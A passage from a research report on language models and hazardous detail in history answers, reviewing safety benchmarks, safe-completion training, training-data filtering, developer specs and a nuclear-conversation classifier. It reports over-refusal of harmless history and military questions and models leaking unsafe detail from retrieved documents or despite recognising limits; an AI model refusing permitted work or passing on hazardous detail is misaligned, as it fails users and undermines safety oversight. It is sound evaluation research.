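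### What this means for grading models

Researchers who test language models often rely on people to decide whether an answer contains a hazardous detail. The declassification record suggests that they should define the task narrowly. A grader asked whether an answer is "sensitive" may react to its subject, as the reviewers did to the word "intelligence". Researchers would do better to ask separately whether the answer contains a technical specific, whether that specific would make a harmful act easier, and whether answering the question required it. Whether a detail is legally secret is a poor guide to any of these answers, as the depot locations show.

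Small grading errors can greatly distort the measured rate of hazardous details when such details are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 answers contain one, and that a grader finds 90 of them but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the 9,900 harmless answers. The grader then flags 90 + 198 = 288 answers. The measured rate would be 2.9 per cent when the true rate is 1 per cent, and more than two thirds of the flagged answers would be harmless, even though the grader judged 97.9 per cent of all the answers correctly.

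Researchers can avoid some of the problems that declassification reviewers face. They can give the same answers to several graders on the same day with the same instructions, whereas the reviewers of the Rwanda memo worked years apart. They can also mix in answers that specialists have already judged, to measure how many hazardous details a grader misses, which the Energy Department's audits could not do. When graders disagree, researchers should check whether the instructions were unclear before deciding that a grader was careless.

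Comparisons between models are usually more reliable than absolute rates. If the same graders judge answers from two models without knowing which model wrote each one, their habits will affect both scores similarly. The comparison could still mislead if one model's more technical style makes graders suspicious, or if one model includes the same detail without the familiar warning signs.

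## Tests of language models on explanatory and ambiguous questions

The best way to measure accidental over-sharing would be to ask models several hundred ordinary history questions and have specialists count the unnecessary technical details in the answers. No published test seems to do this. Researchers have instead tested whether models help too much with ambiguous requests or refuse harmless questions.

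### Matched requests with different purposes

OpenSafeIntent, a test by Uppaal and colleagues, comes closest to this report's subject because it includes requests for explanation and grades what the answers contain. It has 805 prompts in 115 sets. Each set contains a benign, a dual-use and a malicious prompt about the same task, plus four rewordings of the dual-use prompt.

The prompts in a set differ in purpose but ask for the same kind of help in similar detail. For the fictional munitions factory, a benign prompt could come from a safety officer who wants to prevent another explosion, a dual-use prompt would leave the purpose unclear, and a malicious prompt would reveal a wish to cause an explosion. If the prompts were not matched in this way, a model might seem to recognise bad intentions when it was only reacting to more technical language.

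Uppaal and colleagues had two language models summarise unsafe prompts from an existing collection, leaving out the operational details. One of the models, GPT-5.4, then wrote the matched prompts, and the other, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked their purpose and wording. Four computer science students reviewed the results. On average, they agreed that 97.8 per cent of the prompts meant to be dual-use were dual-use, and thought that 92.8 per cent of the sets sounded human.

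Twenty models answered the prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 4 and its harm from 0 to 3, and the researchers reduced the harm grade to safe or unsafe. They then calculated two safety scores. If s is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, and there are N sets, the scores are:

- Mean Safety: the sum of s over all 3N answers, divided by 3N.
- Triplet Safety: the sum over all sets of s(benign) × s(dual-use) × s(malicious), divided by N. The product is 1 only if all three answers in the set are safe.

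Two imaginary models can have the same Mean Safety and very different Triplet Safety:

| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Mean Safety | Triplet Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 of 3 safe | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9/12 = 75% | 3/4 = 75% |
| Model B | 2 of 3 safe | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9/12 = 75% | 1/4 = 25% |

Each model gives three unsafe answers, but Model A's are all on one subject, while Model B's are spread over three. If a share u of all answers is unsafe, Triplet Safety lies between 1 − 3u and 1 − u. Among the real models, GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar Mean Safety, but GPT-5.4 had higher Triplet Safety.

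Triplet Safety does not show which answer in a set was unsafe, so a model that fails only on malicious prompts can score the same as one that fails only on dual-use prompts. The model that fails on dual-use prompts is more likely to give an ordinary reader too much hazardous detail.

Uppaal and colleagues also measured usefulness. They gave unsafe answers a score of zero however helpful they were, much as Yuan and colleagues did in their study of safe-completion training. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best model averaged 0.56 and the typical one 0.42. Malicious prompts lower these averages because they leave little room for an answer that is both useful and safe. When a model answered both the benign and the dual-use prompt safely, the dual-use answer scored only 0.04 lower. Withholding the risky part therefore reduced usefulness only slightly in those cases, though they may have been the easier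 ones.

### Explanations and high-level answers

Uppaal and colleagues define a request for explanation as one from a user who wants to understand something rather than choose it or carry it out. Most history questions fit this description. The models were less consistently safe on these requests than on requests for plans and procedures. A likely reason is that a request for steps is easier to recognise as risky. The test covers six kinds of task. An even split would give each kind only about 19 sets, so small differences between kinds mean little.

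The models' consistency also varied by subject, and was highest for harassment and for weapons and physical harm, and lowest for private data and for hazardous substances such as toxic chemicals. On hazardous substances, the answers to dual-use prompts were still fairly useful, which suggests that the models gave too much help rather than too little. Many industrial accidents involve such substances, so questions about these accidents probably fall in one of the weaker areas.

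A common idea for handling dual-use prompts is to answer only in general terms. To see whether this works, Uppaal and colleagues sorted the answers to such prompts by the kind of help they gave. Refusals were very rare. The table shows the other answers, averaged over the models.

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| High-level, on the original topic | 22% | 58% |
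| Concrete, after recasting the request as a safer task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 22% | 52% |

The high-level answers left out procedures, but the grader still judged more than half of them unsafe, probably because they contained idea hazards. For the most dangerous subjects, limiting an answer to mechanisms may not make it safe.

Answers that first recast the request as a safer task were unsafe much less often, even though they were concrete. For the factory explosion, such an answer might explain which safeguards failed and how an inspector could have noticed the failures. That would satisfy most students, but it would not tell a historian why the chemists had preferred one process to another.

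The percentages do not prove that recasting made the answers safer. The researchers did not assign a kind of answer to each prompt, so the models may have recast the requests that had an obvious safer version and given high-level answers to the hardest ones. That would explain why high-level answers were unsafe slightly more often than direct ones. A fairer comparison would have each model answer the same prompts with and without recasting.

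### Small changes in wording

Each dual-use prompt and its four rewordings form a set that tests whether a model treats the same request consistently. On average, all five answers were safe in 53 per cent of the sets, all five were unsafe in 21 per cent, and only some were safe in 25 per cent.

The subject seems to have mattered more than the wording. The table of answers implies that roughly a third of the answers to dual-use prompts were unsafe. If each answer had independently had that chance of being unsafe, only about 13 per cent of the sets would have contained five safe answers (0.66 to the fifth power), and less than 1 per cent would have contained five unsafe ones. The actual results were much more consistent. Some of the remaining inconsistency may be random, because many of the models ran at default settings that can produce different answers to an identical prompt.

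Two people who want to know the same thing can receive different amounts of hazardous detail if they word their questions differently. A test that words each question only one way could therefore misjudge how a model treats a subject. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports that historical framing changes how safely some models answer. Its grading rules count historical information as unsafe if it is detailed enough for harmful use today.

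### Missing a risk and failing to act on it

A model may give an unsafe answer because it does not recognise the risk, or despite recognising it. To distinguish these failures, Uppaal and colleagues gave each model the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely, without its earlier answers, and asked it whether the right response was an unrestricted answer, a limited answer or a refusal.

If the model chose an unrestricted answer, the researchers counted the case as a detection failure. If it chose a limited answer or a refusal, they counted it as an execution failure, because the original answer had broken a rule that the model could evidently state.

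Both failures were common, but their relative frequency varied by model. GPT-5.4 more often identified the need for limits but had included unsafe detail in its original answer. Models with similar rates of unsafe answers sometimes failed for different reasons, so the same remedy may not suit them all. Teaching a model to recognise dangerous subjects would not help much if it already recognises them.

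The method probably overstates how much risk a model recognises while answering, because asking it how to respond to a prompt hints that the prompt may be risky. A student who asks about a wartime accident gives no such hint, so models may miss risks more often in ordinary use than in this test.

### How far the results apply to ordinary questions

A language model wrote OpenSafeIntent's prompts, and the researchers selected them because their purpose was disputable, whereas most history questions are plainly harmless. The share of unsafe answers in the test therefore does not estimate how often a curious reader receives hazardous detail. Each prompt also stands alone, while real users often ask follow-up questions, which may lead the model from explaining the cause of an accident to explaining its mechanism.

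The automatic grader was least reliable on the dual-use prompts. The four students graded the harm in one model's answers to 120 prompts, and Uppaal and colleagues compared the students' average grade with the automatic one. On the four-level harm scale, the two grades differed by an average of 0.78 points for dual-use prompts, but by only about 0.2 for benign and malicious ones. Nearly all of the dual-use difference came from the grader rating answers as less harmful than the students did, by 0.71 points on average. The published rates of unsafe answers may therefore be too low.

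The students are not a perfect standard either. Like the declassification reviewers who deleted different parts of the same memo, they disagreed with one another, most of all about dual-use answers. One student's grade on those answers differed from the average of the other three by 0.56 points, about twice the difference on the other prompts. The students were also computer scientists, and a chemist or a weapons specialist might have judged some answers very differently.

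Two of the 20 models had also helped to make the test. GPT-5.4 wrote prompts that it then answered, and it ranked first on usefulness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded all the models' answers, including its own, and ranked second. Both may simply be good models, but a grader from outside the comparison would have removed the doubt about whether their roles affected their rankings.

Tests with real users' questions have found lower rates. In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 3,077 questions that people had asked chatbots between 2023 and 2025. All three models are also in OpenSafeIntent. About 4.6 per cent of the answers failed a check for information that someone could directly use to cause harm. The rate was 4.0 per cent for factual questions and 5.2 per cent for analytical ones, which call for interpretation or judgement.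 The difference was not statistically significant, so the test gives little support to the idea that explanations are riskier.

The two tests count different things. The WildSEEK check covers ready-to-use material, such as working attack software or step-by-step instructions for a crime, so it could pass an answer that revealed a useful mechanism. Across the study's criteria, the automatic grader missed about a quarter of the failures that people had identified and raised some false alarms. If these overall error rates applied to this check, the true rate would be about 5.3 per cent.

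All the questions in WildSEEK come from topics on which a bad answer could do damage. Most are about health, money, or morals and religion, and only 334 concern security and personal safety. The 4.6 per cent figure may therefore be too high for questions in general and too low for questions about how a weapons programme succeeded.

### Answers drawn from supplied documents

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search the web or a company's files before answering and give the model the documents they find along with the question. This can reduce invented facts, but it also gives the model technical text that it might not have been able to reproduce from training alone.

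Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, tested how such documents affect safety. They used 346 harmful questions whose answers appeared in Wikipedia articles and put them to five small models that anyone can download. Each model answered every question under four conditions:

- with no documents
- with a group of documents, one of which contained the harmful answer
- with documents on the same subject that did not contain the answer
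- with randomly chosen documents on harmless subjects

With no documents, the models correctly gave the harmful information in 6 to 26 per cent of their answers, depending on the model. When one of the documents contained the information, this rose to 41 to 91 per cent. With documents only on the same subject, it was 4 to 19 per cent, and with random documents it was at most about 3 per cent. The models' safety training evidently did much less to stop them from repeating harmful information from a document than from recalling it.

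A model's behaviour without documents also did not reliably predict its behaviour with them. Qwen 2.5 7B was the third safest of the five models without documents, but the least safe when a document contained the answer. It also gave more unsafe answers with documents that were only related to the subject than with none. In one case it wrote that the documents lacked the requested information, then gave harmful advice anyway, presumably from its training. Most of the other models did not show this pattern clearly.

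The models were safest with random documents partly because they often replied that the documents did not contain the answer. That reply comes from a lack of information, so it is weak evidence of caution. The same model might repeat the hazardous detail if a better search found it.

Three automatic classifiers judged whether each answer was harmful, and the majority decided. They agreed only moderately, with pairs scoring between 0.47 and 0.66 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When Indira Saravanan and Fraser read some of the answers, they found accurate ones that the classifiers had passed but probably should have flagged, typically descriptions of historical events or nonviolent crimes. Automatic counts of harmful answers may therefore be too low for the kind of answer a history student receives.

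All the questions in this test asked for something harmful. A student's question about an accident does not ask for a temperature, so a model given the inquiry report might leave the figure out, but the test cannot show how often it would. WildSEEK offers a little evidence about ordinary questions. Without web search, 4.7 per cent of answers failed its check for harmful information, and with web search 4.4 per cent did. Supplied documents may matter mainly when they contain a hazardous detail and the question leads towards it. They also add more uplift when the model found them than when the user pasted them in.

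### Refusals of harmless history and military questions

Other tests measure over-refusal, the opposite failure. *XSTest* (2023), an early one, used safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused 6.4 per cent of them. Yuan, Nie and colleagues extended this test in *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025). Their version includes 25 safe questions about historical events, such as the consequences of a massacre, and is the closest thing to a set of ordinary history questions.

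Qwen2-VL refused 12 of the 25 history questions and DeepSeek-Coder refused 5, while DeepSeek-R1 answered them all. Developers built Qwen2-VL largely to interpret images and DeepSeek-Coder to write programs, so their results may be weak evidence about general chatbots. DeepSeek-R1 also complied with more of the test's unsafe prompts than the other models did. The researchers read the answers only to see whether the models had refused, so a model with a perfect score on the history questions could still have included unnecessary technical detail.

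A few details in a long historical text can also lead a model to refuse it. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly asked models to copy out Wikipedia text on 421 social issues. Overall refusal rates were low, from 1.2 per cent for GPT-5 to 3.9 per cent for GPT-4.1. In September 2025, however, GPT-5 began to refuse the page "History of abortion", with the explanation that it included "potentially dangerous procedural details". In a follow-up test, GPT-4.1 refused the same page all 100 times.

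The model had to copy the text exactly, so it could not give a partial answer by leaving out a sentence. If a student had asked for a summary, the model could have described the history without the procedures. The stated reason for refusing may not have been the real one, and a refusal does not establish that the page was dangerous. Dai and colleagues also ran the text through OpenAI's moderation filter, a separate automatic classifier, and violence accounted for 81.5 per cent of what it flagged. The flagged material included educational and historical text, as well as a biographical passage about a fatal car accident.

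On military questions, the measured refusal rate depends heavily on which questions researchers choose. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules on the use of force and military ethics. Six models refused between 0.4 and 1.7 per cent of the questions, and the others refused none. Overall, the models refused 33 times in nearly 11,000 attempts, or about 0.3 per cent. Johns and colleagues called refusal a distinct failure, but "not a dominant one".

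The low refusal rate is partly a result of the study's design. Johns and colleagues reviewed the questions to avoid violent content, so that particular words would not trigger safety filters, and the models only had to pick a letter. Even so, ordinary military terms seemed to cause some refusals. The count may also include a few answers that were in the wrong format, because they treated any reply other than A, B or C as a refusal.

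FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, found far higher refusal rates. US Army veterans wrote 221 realistic questions that they expected models to treat as unsafe. Across 31 publicly available models, outright refusals ranged from 25.8 per cent for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2 per cent for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. DeepSeek R1 refused only 1.3 per cent of the questions in ARMOR 2025, so the choice of questions can change one model's refusal rate about twentyfold.

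These figures do not measure how often models refuse soldiers' questions in general, since the veterans chose the questions most likely to be refused. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that makes military models and benefits if general ones look unsuitable. It is unclear how many of the refusals were mistakes. A soldier may legitimately need an answer that would be hazardous in public, and a public chatbot usually cannot check who is asking.

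A model sometimes returns no answer. In *EducationQ*, Shi, Liang and Xu (2025) had 14 models act as teachers on 1,498 exam questions. Two OpenAI models, o1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, consistently gave no reply to one question about the Vietnam War. The question concerned political divisions and the war's effect on society, so a good answer had no obvious need for hazardous detail. Shi and colleagues suspected that OpenAI's content moderation had blocked the replies but could not confirm it. One question can't show how often this happens, but a student who gets a blank reply cannot tell whether the subject is forbidden or the software has failed.

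Developers can adjust such filters separately from the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote an automatic classifier's rules to allow more benign uses and then retrained the classifier. The company also checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests.

A model that rarely refuses benign requests can still give too much detail. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Opus 5 model had one of the lowest rates of refusing benign requests of any recent model. In some longer conversations about reducing the harm from risky behaviour, however, its answers tended to be longer and more detailed than the company wanted.

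## Training models to answer without the hazardous detail

Developers can train a model to leave hazardous detail out of its answers. OpenAI described one way to do this in its August 2025 study of safe completion. Developers can also remove the detail from the training text so that the model never learns it, which several research teams explored in 2025 and 2026. Some developers publish rules for how their models should answer, and these rules cover history questions in varying depth.

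### From judging the request to judging the answer

OpenAI's earlier o3 model learned to judge requests by their wording, which is a poor guide to the danger because an attacker can use the same answer however the request was phrased. Yuan and colleagues add that, with this kind of training, safety policy writers must either forbid a whole dual-use subject, such as virology, or allow it and accept that some full answers will be dangerous.

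Safe completion shifts the judgement to the answer. The model learns to choose between three kinds of response:

- A direct answer deals with a harmless question in full.
- A safe completion, in the narrow sense, gives high-level guidance without operational detail when the policy restricts the content but does not forbid it outright.
- A refusal with redirection politely declines, gives a brief reason and suggests a safer alternative.

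Training has two stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model from worked examples, which OpenAI prepares as follows:

1. Each prompt belongs to a safety category, such as illicit behaviour or privacy, with a written policy on what makes an answer unsafe.
2. The researchers attach the policy to the prompt and tell a reasoning model to consult it. They record the model's reasoning and its answer.
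3. A second model, which can also read the policy, discards examples with unsafe answers.
4. The new model trains on the prompt without the policy, and learns to produce the recorded reasoning and answer.

The recorded reasoning refers to a policy that the new model cannot see, so the model has to learn what the policy requires. This gives a public model a rough equivalent of a classification officer's guide. OpenAI had used the same technique for o3, but the instructions attached in that case told the model to decide whether to comply or refuse.

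In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to safety-related prompts. Two other models score each answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

### The reward for a safe and helpful answer

The safety score, s, runs from 0 to 1. An answer that fully follows the policy gets 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and a borderline or minor one gets something in between. The helpfulness score, h, also runs from 0 to 1. An answer can earn it directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering relevant alternatives or a well-explained refusal. The reward is the product of the two:

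r = h × s

Suppose the model writes three answers to the student's question about the fictional munitions factory. The scores here are invented:

| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full account with temperatures and quantities | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Causes and mechanism without the parameters | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Training would push the model strongly towards the second answer. Because OpenAI multiplies the scores, extra helpfulness does not raise the total when the safety score is 0. If OpenAI had added them, the full account would have scored 1.0 and the refusal 1.1, so a dangerous answer would have scored almost as well as a harmless one.

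The formula penalizes minor violations less heavily. If the safety model classified the temperatures as ordinary historical detail and scored the full account 0.95, the account's reward would also be 0.95, higher than that of the version without them. With these helpfulness scores, the full account earns the higher reward whenever its safety score is above 0.9, and training then teaches the model to include the temperatures.

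To prevent this, the safety model could penalise the parameters more heavily, which risks penalising harmless numbers too, or the helpfulness model could give no credit for details the question did not need. If both answers scored 0.9 for helpfulness, even a tiny safety penalty would favour leaving the parameters out. The second option suits accidental over-sharing better, because the student loses nothing. It would require a different definition of helpfulness from OpenAI's published grading guide, which gives its top mark to detailed answers and has no separate penalty for unnecessary detail.

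The reward is also higher when the model is open about refusing, because a transparent explanation counts as indirect help. That seems right when a user has asked for a value and the model won't give it. But when a student has just asked why a factory exploded, saying that a temperature is missing would only draw attention to it.

### Meaningful facilitation

The safety score depends on the written policy, and OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour along with the training method. The test used to be whether a prompt requested advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or closely resembled such a request. It is now whether the answer would provide "meaningful facilitation", which Yuan and colleagues define as materially lowering the barrier to harmful action. The kinds of help covered include procedures, troubleshooting, sensitive data and ideas.

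Near the threshold, the model may still give general information, such as a broad overview of commonly known methods when asked about the tactics of car thieves. But if a user clearly states a wish to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even the general information it would give other users.

This threshold is close to a test of uplift, because it concerns how much an answer adds to what someone can do. It also covers more than recipes, since an explanation of why one batch failed, which the student reads as history, helps someone trying to make the factory's product troubleshoot. But the policy is aimed at highly actionable or targeted support for wrongdoing. A single number in a story about wartime managers may not look like that, and a grader who reads the answer as a whole could easily let it pass.

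A historical framing does not by itself make a request benign, since the study's grading guide counts a historical description of a bomb recipe as dual-use. The student does not ask for a recipe, so the question about the factory would probably count as benign. High-level answers, the recommended response to restricted content, can also be unsafe. In the OpenSafeIntent test, more than half of the high-level answers to dual-use prompts were rated unsafe.

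### What the experiments found

Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons. In the controlled one, they trained two models that resembled OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in whether their safety training used refusals or safe completion. The other compared two released models: o3, which was trained to refuse, and GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained to use safe completion. The released models also differed in design, training data and general ability, so GPT-5 Thinking's better results cannot all be attributed to safe completion.

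The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from anonymised ChatGPT conversations, two thirds of them about illicit behaviour. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model graded each answer as safe or unsafe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4. In a separate test on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five people compared each pair of answers without knowing which model had written them.

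| Measure | Controlled pair: change with safe completion | Released pair: GPT-5 compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety on benign prompts | About the same | Better |
| Safety on dual-use prompts | Better | Better by 9 percentage points |
| Safety on malicious prompts | About the same | Better by 10 percentage points |
| Helpfulness of safe answers | Slightly better on benign and dual-use prompts, over 1 point better on malicious ones | Better on all three |
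| Answers that people rated safe | 90%, up from 87% | 90%, compared with 85% |
| How often people found its answer more helpful | 53%, against 30% for the other model | 56%, against 32% for o3 |

The controlled pair is the better evidence that the method itself works. The method made answers to dual-use prompts safer without making the model less helpful. The largest gain in helpfulness matters little to someone reading about history, because it came on malicious prompts, where a bare refusal had scored 1 and a safety warning or a harmless alternative scored more.

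The controlled pair showed no clear gain in safety on benign prompts, the result most relevant to a curious student. Models seldom break a safety policy on plainly harmless questions, so there may have been little room for improvement. The test could also have missed unnecessary hazardous detail, because it measured whether answers broke OpenAI's policy, and an answer with one unnecessary temperature could pass. It is also unclear whether the safety-related prompts in the second stage of training would include ordinary history questions. If they do not, the model has to apply to those questions a habit it learned from more suspicious requests.

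Safe completion also seemed to make the remaining mistakes less serious. A model graded how harmful each unsafe answer was, without seeing OpenAI's policy, and both safe-completion models gave fewer of the more harmful answers. The clearest figures come from 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of which were harmless but looked dangerous. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers to these prompts, 11.0 per cent were moderately harmful and 3.7 per cent highly harmful, a total of 14.7 per cent, compared with 42.7 per cent for o3.

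Those percentages are shares of the unsafe answers only. If each model had given unsafe answers to 10 per cent of the prompts, about 1.5 per cent of all GPT-5's answers and 4.3 per cent of o3's would have been moderately or highly harmful. The real gap was wider because GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers. But these figures compare the released models. In the controlled comparison on the same biology prompts, safe completion only matched refusal training on safety, while helpfulness rose by about half a point on the four-point scale.

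The controlled safe-completion model did slightly worse than the comparison model on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, though the researchers think the extra failures were mostly minor. Some extra failures are to be expected, since a model that helps with part of a request will sometimes reveal hazardous detail that a refusal would not.

OpenAI trained the models to follow its policy and then graded them against the same policy. The human ratings are a more independent check, because the reviewers did not see the policy and used their own judgement. They gave the lowest safety rating a third less often to the safe-completion model than to the other model in the controlled pair, and half as often to GPT-5 as to o3. However, the reviewers were chosen for their record on general office and research work, so they could overlook a technical figure that a chemist would notice.

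OpenAI adopted the method for both the reasoning and chat versions of GPT-5. It then updated its written rules in September 2025 to recommend safe completion as the style of refusal, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

### Removing hazardous text before training

A model trained this way has still learned the hazardous detail and may reveal it by mistake. If it had never learned the detail, it could not recall it in answer to any question. *Deep Ignorance* describes an attempt to train models that durably lack knowledge related to biological threats without losing much general knowledge. A filter screened the training data in stages, using simple rules to pick out suspicious documents and a trained classifier to examine them.

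Experiments with weapons and medical text showed that filtering weakens the targeted abilities, but they covered whole fields of knowledge. A figure that appears once in an accident inquiry is harder to filter out, because the rest of the document is about managers, shifts and funerals.

Filtering too much out of the training data weakens a model's general knowledge, although deleting words instead of whole documents limits the damage. The greatest loss for a history student would be the explanation of how events happened. A model that had learned nothing about heat-producing reactions could list the events at the factory but not explain why a shorter cooling step mattered, and it might invent an explanation.

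Rathi and Radford accept that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, where the concern is the behaviour users see rather than the model's underlying knowledge. They still consider filtering safer because later safety training is not yet robust. They suggest that a company could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users a complete one. The company could make the complete model by teaching the filtered one the missing material, which would be fairly efficient for the company but expensive for an adversary. An engineer who designs cooling equipment could then get the safe temperature and the student would get the story, provided the company could reliably decide whom to trust.

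Token Inoculation keeps the hazardous knowledge in a single model and controls access to it. According to *Mark, Don't Erase*, the model learns to give hazardous answers only when its reply starts with a special marker, and to refuse otherwise. The company's software adds the marker, and a user who pastes it into a question still gets a refusal. Anyone who found another way to insert it would have access to everything the filter would have removed, so the paper recommends the method as one layer of protection among several. The method also brings back the choice between answering and refusing that safe completion was designed to avoid, so a student whose history question touched a marked subject might get a refusal when a partial answer would have been enough.

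Filtering helps much less when a model can look things up. Even if a filter has removed every copy of the inquiry into the factory explosion from the training text, the student's chatbot may find the inquiry through a web search, which puts the temperature in its input. The models in RAG-Safety-Bench repeated harmful information from supplied documents far more often than they recalled it unaided, and filtering their training text would not have removed it from those documents. Filtering still makes sense for a model that people download and run without a search tool, although they can add one.

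Safe completion should carry over to answers based on search results more easily than the safety training of the RAG-Safety-Bench models did, because the reward applies to the finished answer wherever its facts came from. A company could also screen search results before the model reads them. This would be difficult for the same reason as screening training text, but the company would only have to check a few pages for each question.

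Current practice can be less ambitious than these proposals. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes how Beam's developers removed duplicates, sexual and other unsuitable material, and unnecessary personal data before training. They planned for later filters to detect individual kinds of harm. In the meantime, they trained a separate version of the model on safety principles and used it as one of two teachers for the final model. Removing duplicates may help a little with hazardous detail, because models memorise repeated passages more readily, but the same hazardous figure can remain in many differently worded accounts.

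*Position* (2026), a paper on how governments could use safety methods for censorship, points out that filtering training data with lists of words and blocked websites can remove specific facts or historical events from a model's knowledge. More advanced filters can remove concepts or viewpoints. Someone who tampers with public data can also influence other companies' models without those companies knowing. A reader who gets no answer about a massacre cannot tell whether the model was never taught about it or the event left few records. This risk is a good reason for developers to disclose what they remove, although the paper does not show that filters for weapons knowledge have been misused.

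### What developers' rules say about historical answers

A developer's written rules show what it is trying to train a model to do. The rules OpenAI announced in February 2025, in *sharing the latest model spec*, held that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion", as long as the model does not cause significant harm, but still forbade detailed instructions for building a bomb. A model following these rules should be willing to discuss the history of almost any weapon.

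Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, historical or educational context can justify sensitive content, such as a graphic description of violence, but not an information hazard. A model may therefore describe the injuries at the factory to a historian, but it may not give the historian instructions for making the product. The rule is at the highest level of authority in the document, so neither a user nor a company that builds a history app on the model can override it.

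Under the 2025 rules, a model handling information with both harmful and legitimate uses should keep to neutral facts and leave out detailed procedures, calculations and any "strategic insights" that would make harm more likely. The last item is important for explanations because it could cover an account of which of several approaches succeeded, even if the account contained no numbers. The rules are less clear about isolated technical details. They forbid exact quantities and temperatures in a drug recipe, but a single temperature in an accident report is neither a recipe nor a step, so a model could include it and still follow the letter of the rules.

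Under the exception for pasted text, a model may summarise or translate hazardous material that a user has supplied, but it may not add to it, correct it or infer missing parts. If someone pastes in a declassified report with several figures blacked out, the model can explain the report but should not fill in the figures. The exception does not apply if the user gives only a document's title or web address.

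OpenAI has since revised the document several times. Its release notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 updates do not mention a change to the rule on hazardous information. The October 2026 version puts more weight on judgement, and OpenAI wants models to handle situations their instructions do not explicitly address. One of its five values is to minimise harm, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Mowshowitz noted many small changes of wording but found the firmest limits, the "red line principles", unchanged. The 2025 rule on historical questions has therefore probably survived in substance.

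People other than the student who asked may foreseeably use an answer, so a model has some reason to leave out a hazardous detail even when the student seems trustworthy. Faithfulness to human intent is another reason to omit it, because the student wanted an explanation and not a set of process conditions.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are a separate set of rules for people who use its products, and OpenAI can remove access for those who break them. This may deter deliberate misuse, but it does not stop a model from giving a student more detail than a harmless question requires.

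Anthropic relies on a document it calls a constitution. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' stated rules, describes it as a set of behavioural principles that Anthropic uses in training, partly to give Claude models traits such as curiosity and thoughtfulness. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the difference grew in October 2026.

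Rules and judgement each have a weakness in handling incidental detail. A rule against exact temperatures is easy to check, but it may miss a dangerous hint that contains no number. A model with good judgement might leave out the hint and keep a harmless number. But outsiders would find it harder to say in advance what such a model should do, and therefore to show that it had failed. Curiosity could also make answers longer, if a model that finds the chemistry interesting assumes that the student will too.

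Published rules describe intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Cornelißen (2026) quotes this remark in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* and concludes that only using the models can show how closely they follow the spec.

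## Automatic monitoring of real conversations

Written rules and prepared tests do not show what models tell people in ordinary use, so some developers also run automatic classifiers over real conversations. The best-documented example is a classifier that Anthropic announced in August 2025, which sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into concerning and benign. Anthropic developed it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons stockpile.

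### Building a classifier without sharing data

NNSA staff had been red-teaming Anthropic's models since April 2024, trying to make them misbehave to find weaknesses. They worked in a top secret environment, and Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed no leading model had been used in one before. After a year of these tests, NNSA gave the company a list of indicators for distinguishing conversations about developing weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

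NNSA wrote the list at a level of secrecy low enough for Anthropic's staff to use it. The list therefore works rather like a classification guide for people outside government, and like such a guide, it could itself reveal sensitive information. Vaguer indicators would be safer to share but would also match harmless conversations. Anthropic did not publish the list, so outsiders cannot tell how much NNSA left out to make it safer to share.

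The simplest way to check the classifier would have been for NNSA's experts to read real conversations and mark the concerning ones. But Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy. NNSA, for its part, had to keep some information classified, so it could not hand over everything it knew about what makes a conversation dangerous. The two sides used artificial prompts instead:

1. NNSA supplied example prompts.
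2. Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of test prompts, some concerning and some benign, each with an expected label.
3. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent NNSA the results.
4. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores agreed with the expected labels, and Anthropic refined the system in response. They then repeated the cycle.

A company spokesperson said there were more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

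NNSA's checks are a strength because its staff, unlike the graders in most tests of models, know which nuclear subjects matter. However, they checked only invented prompts, so their approval does not cover real conversations.

### What a test of about 300 prompts can establish

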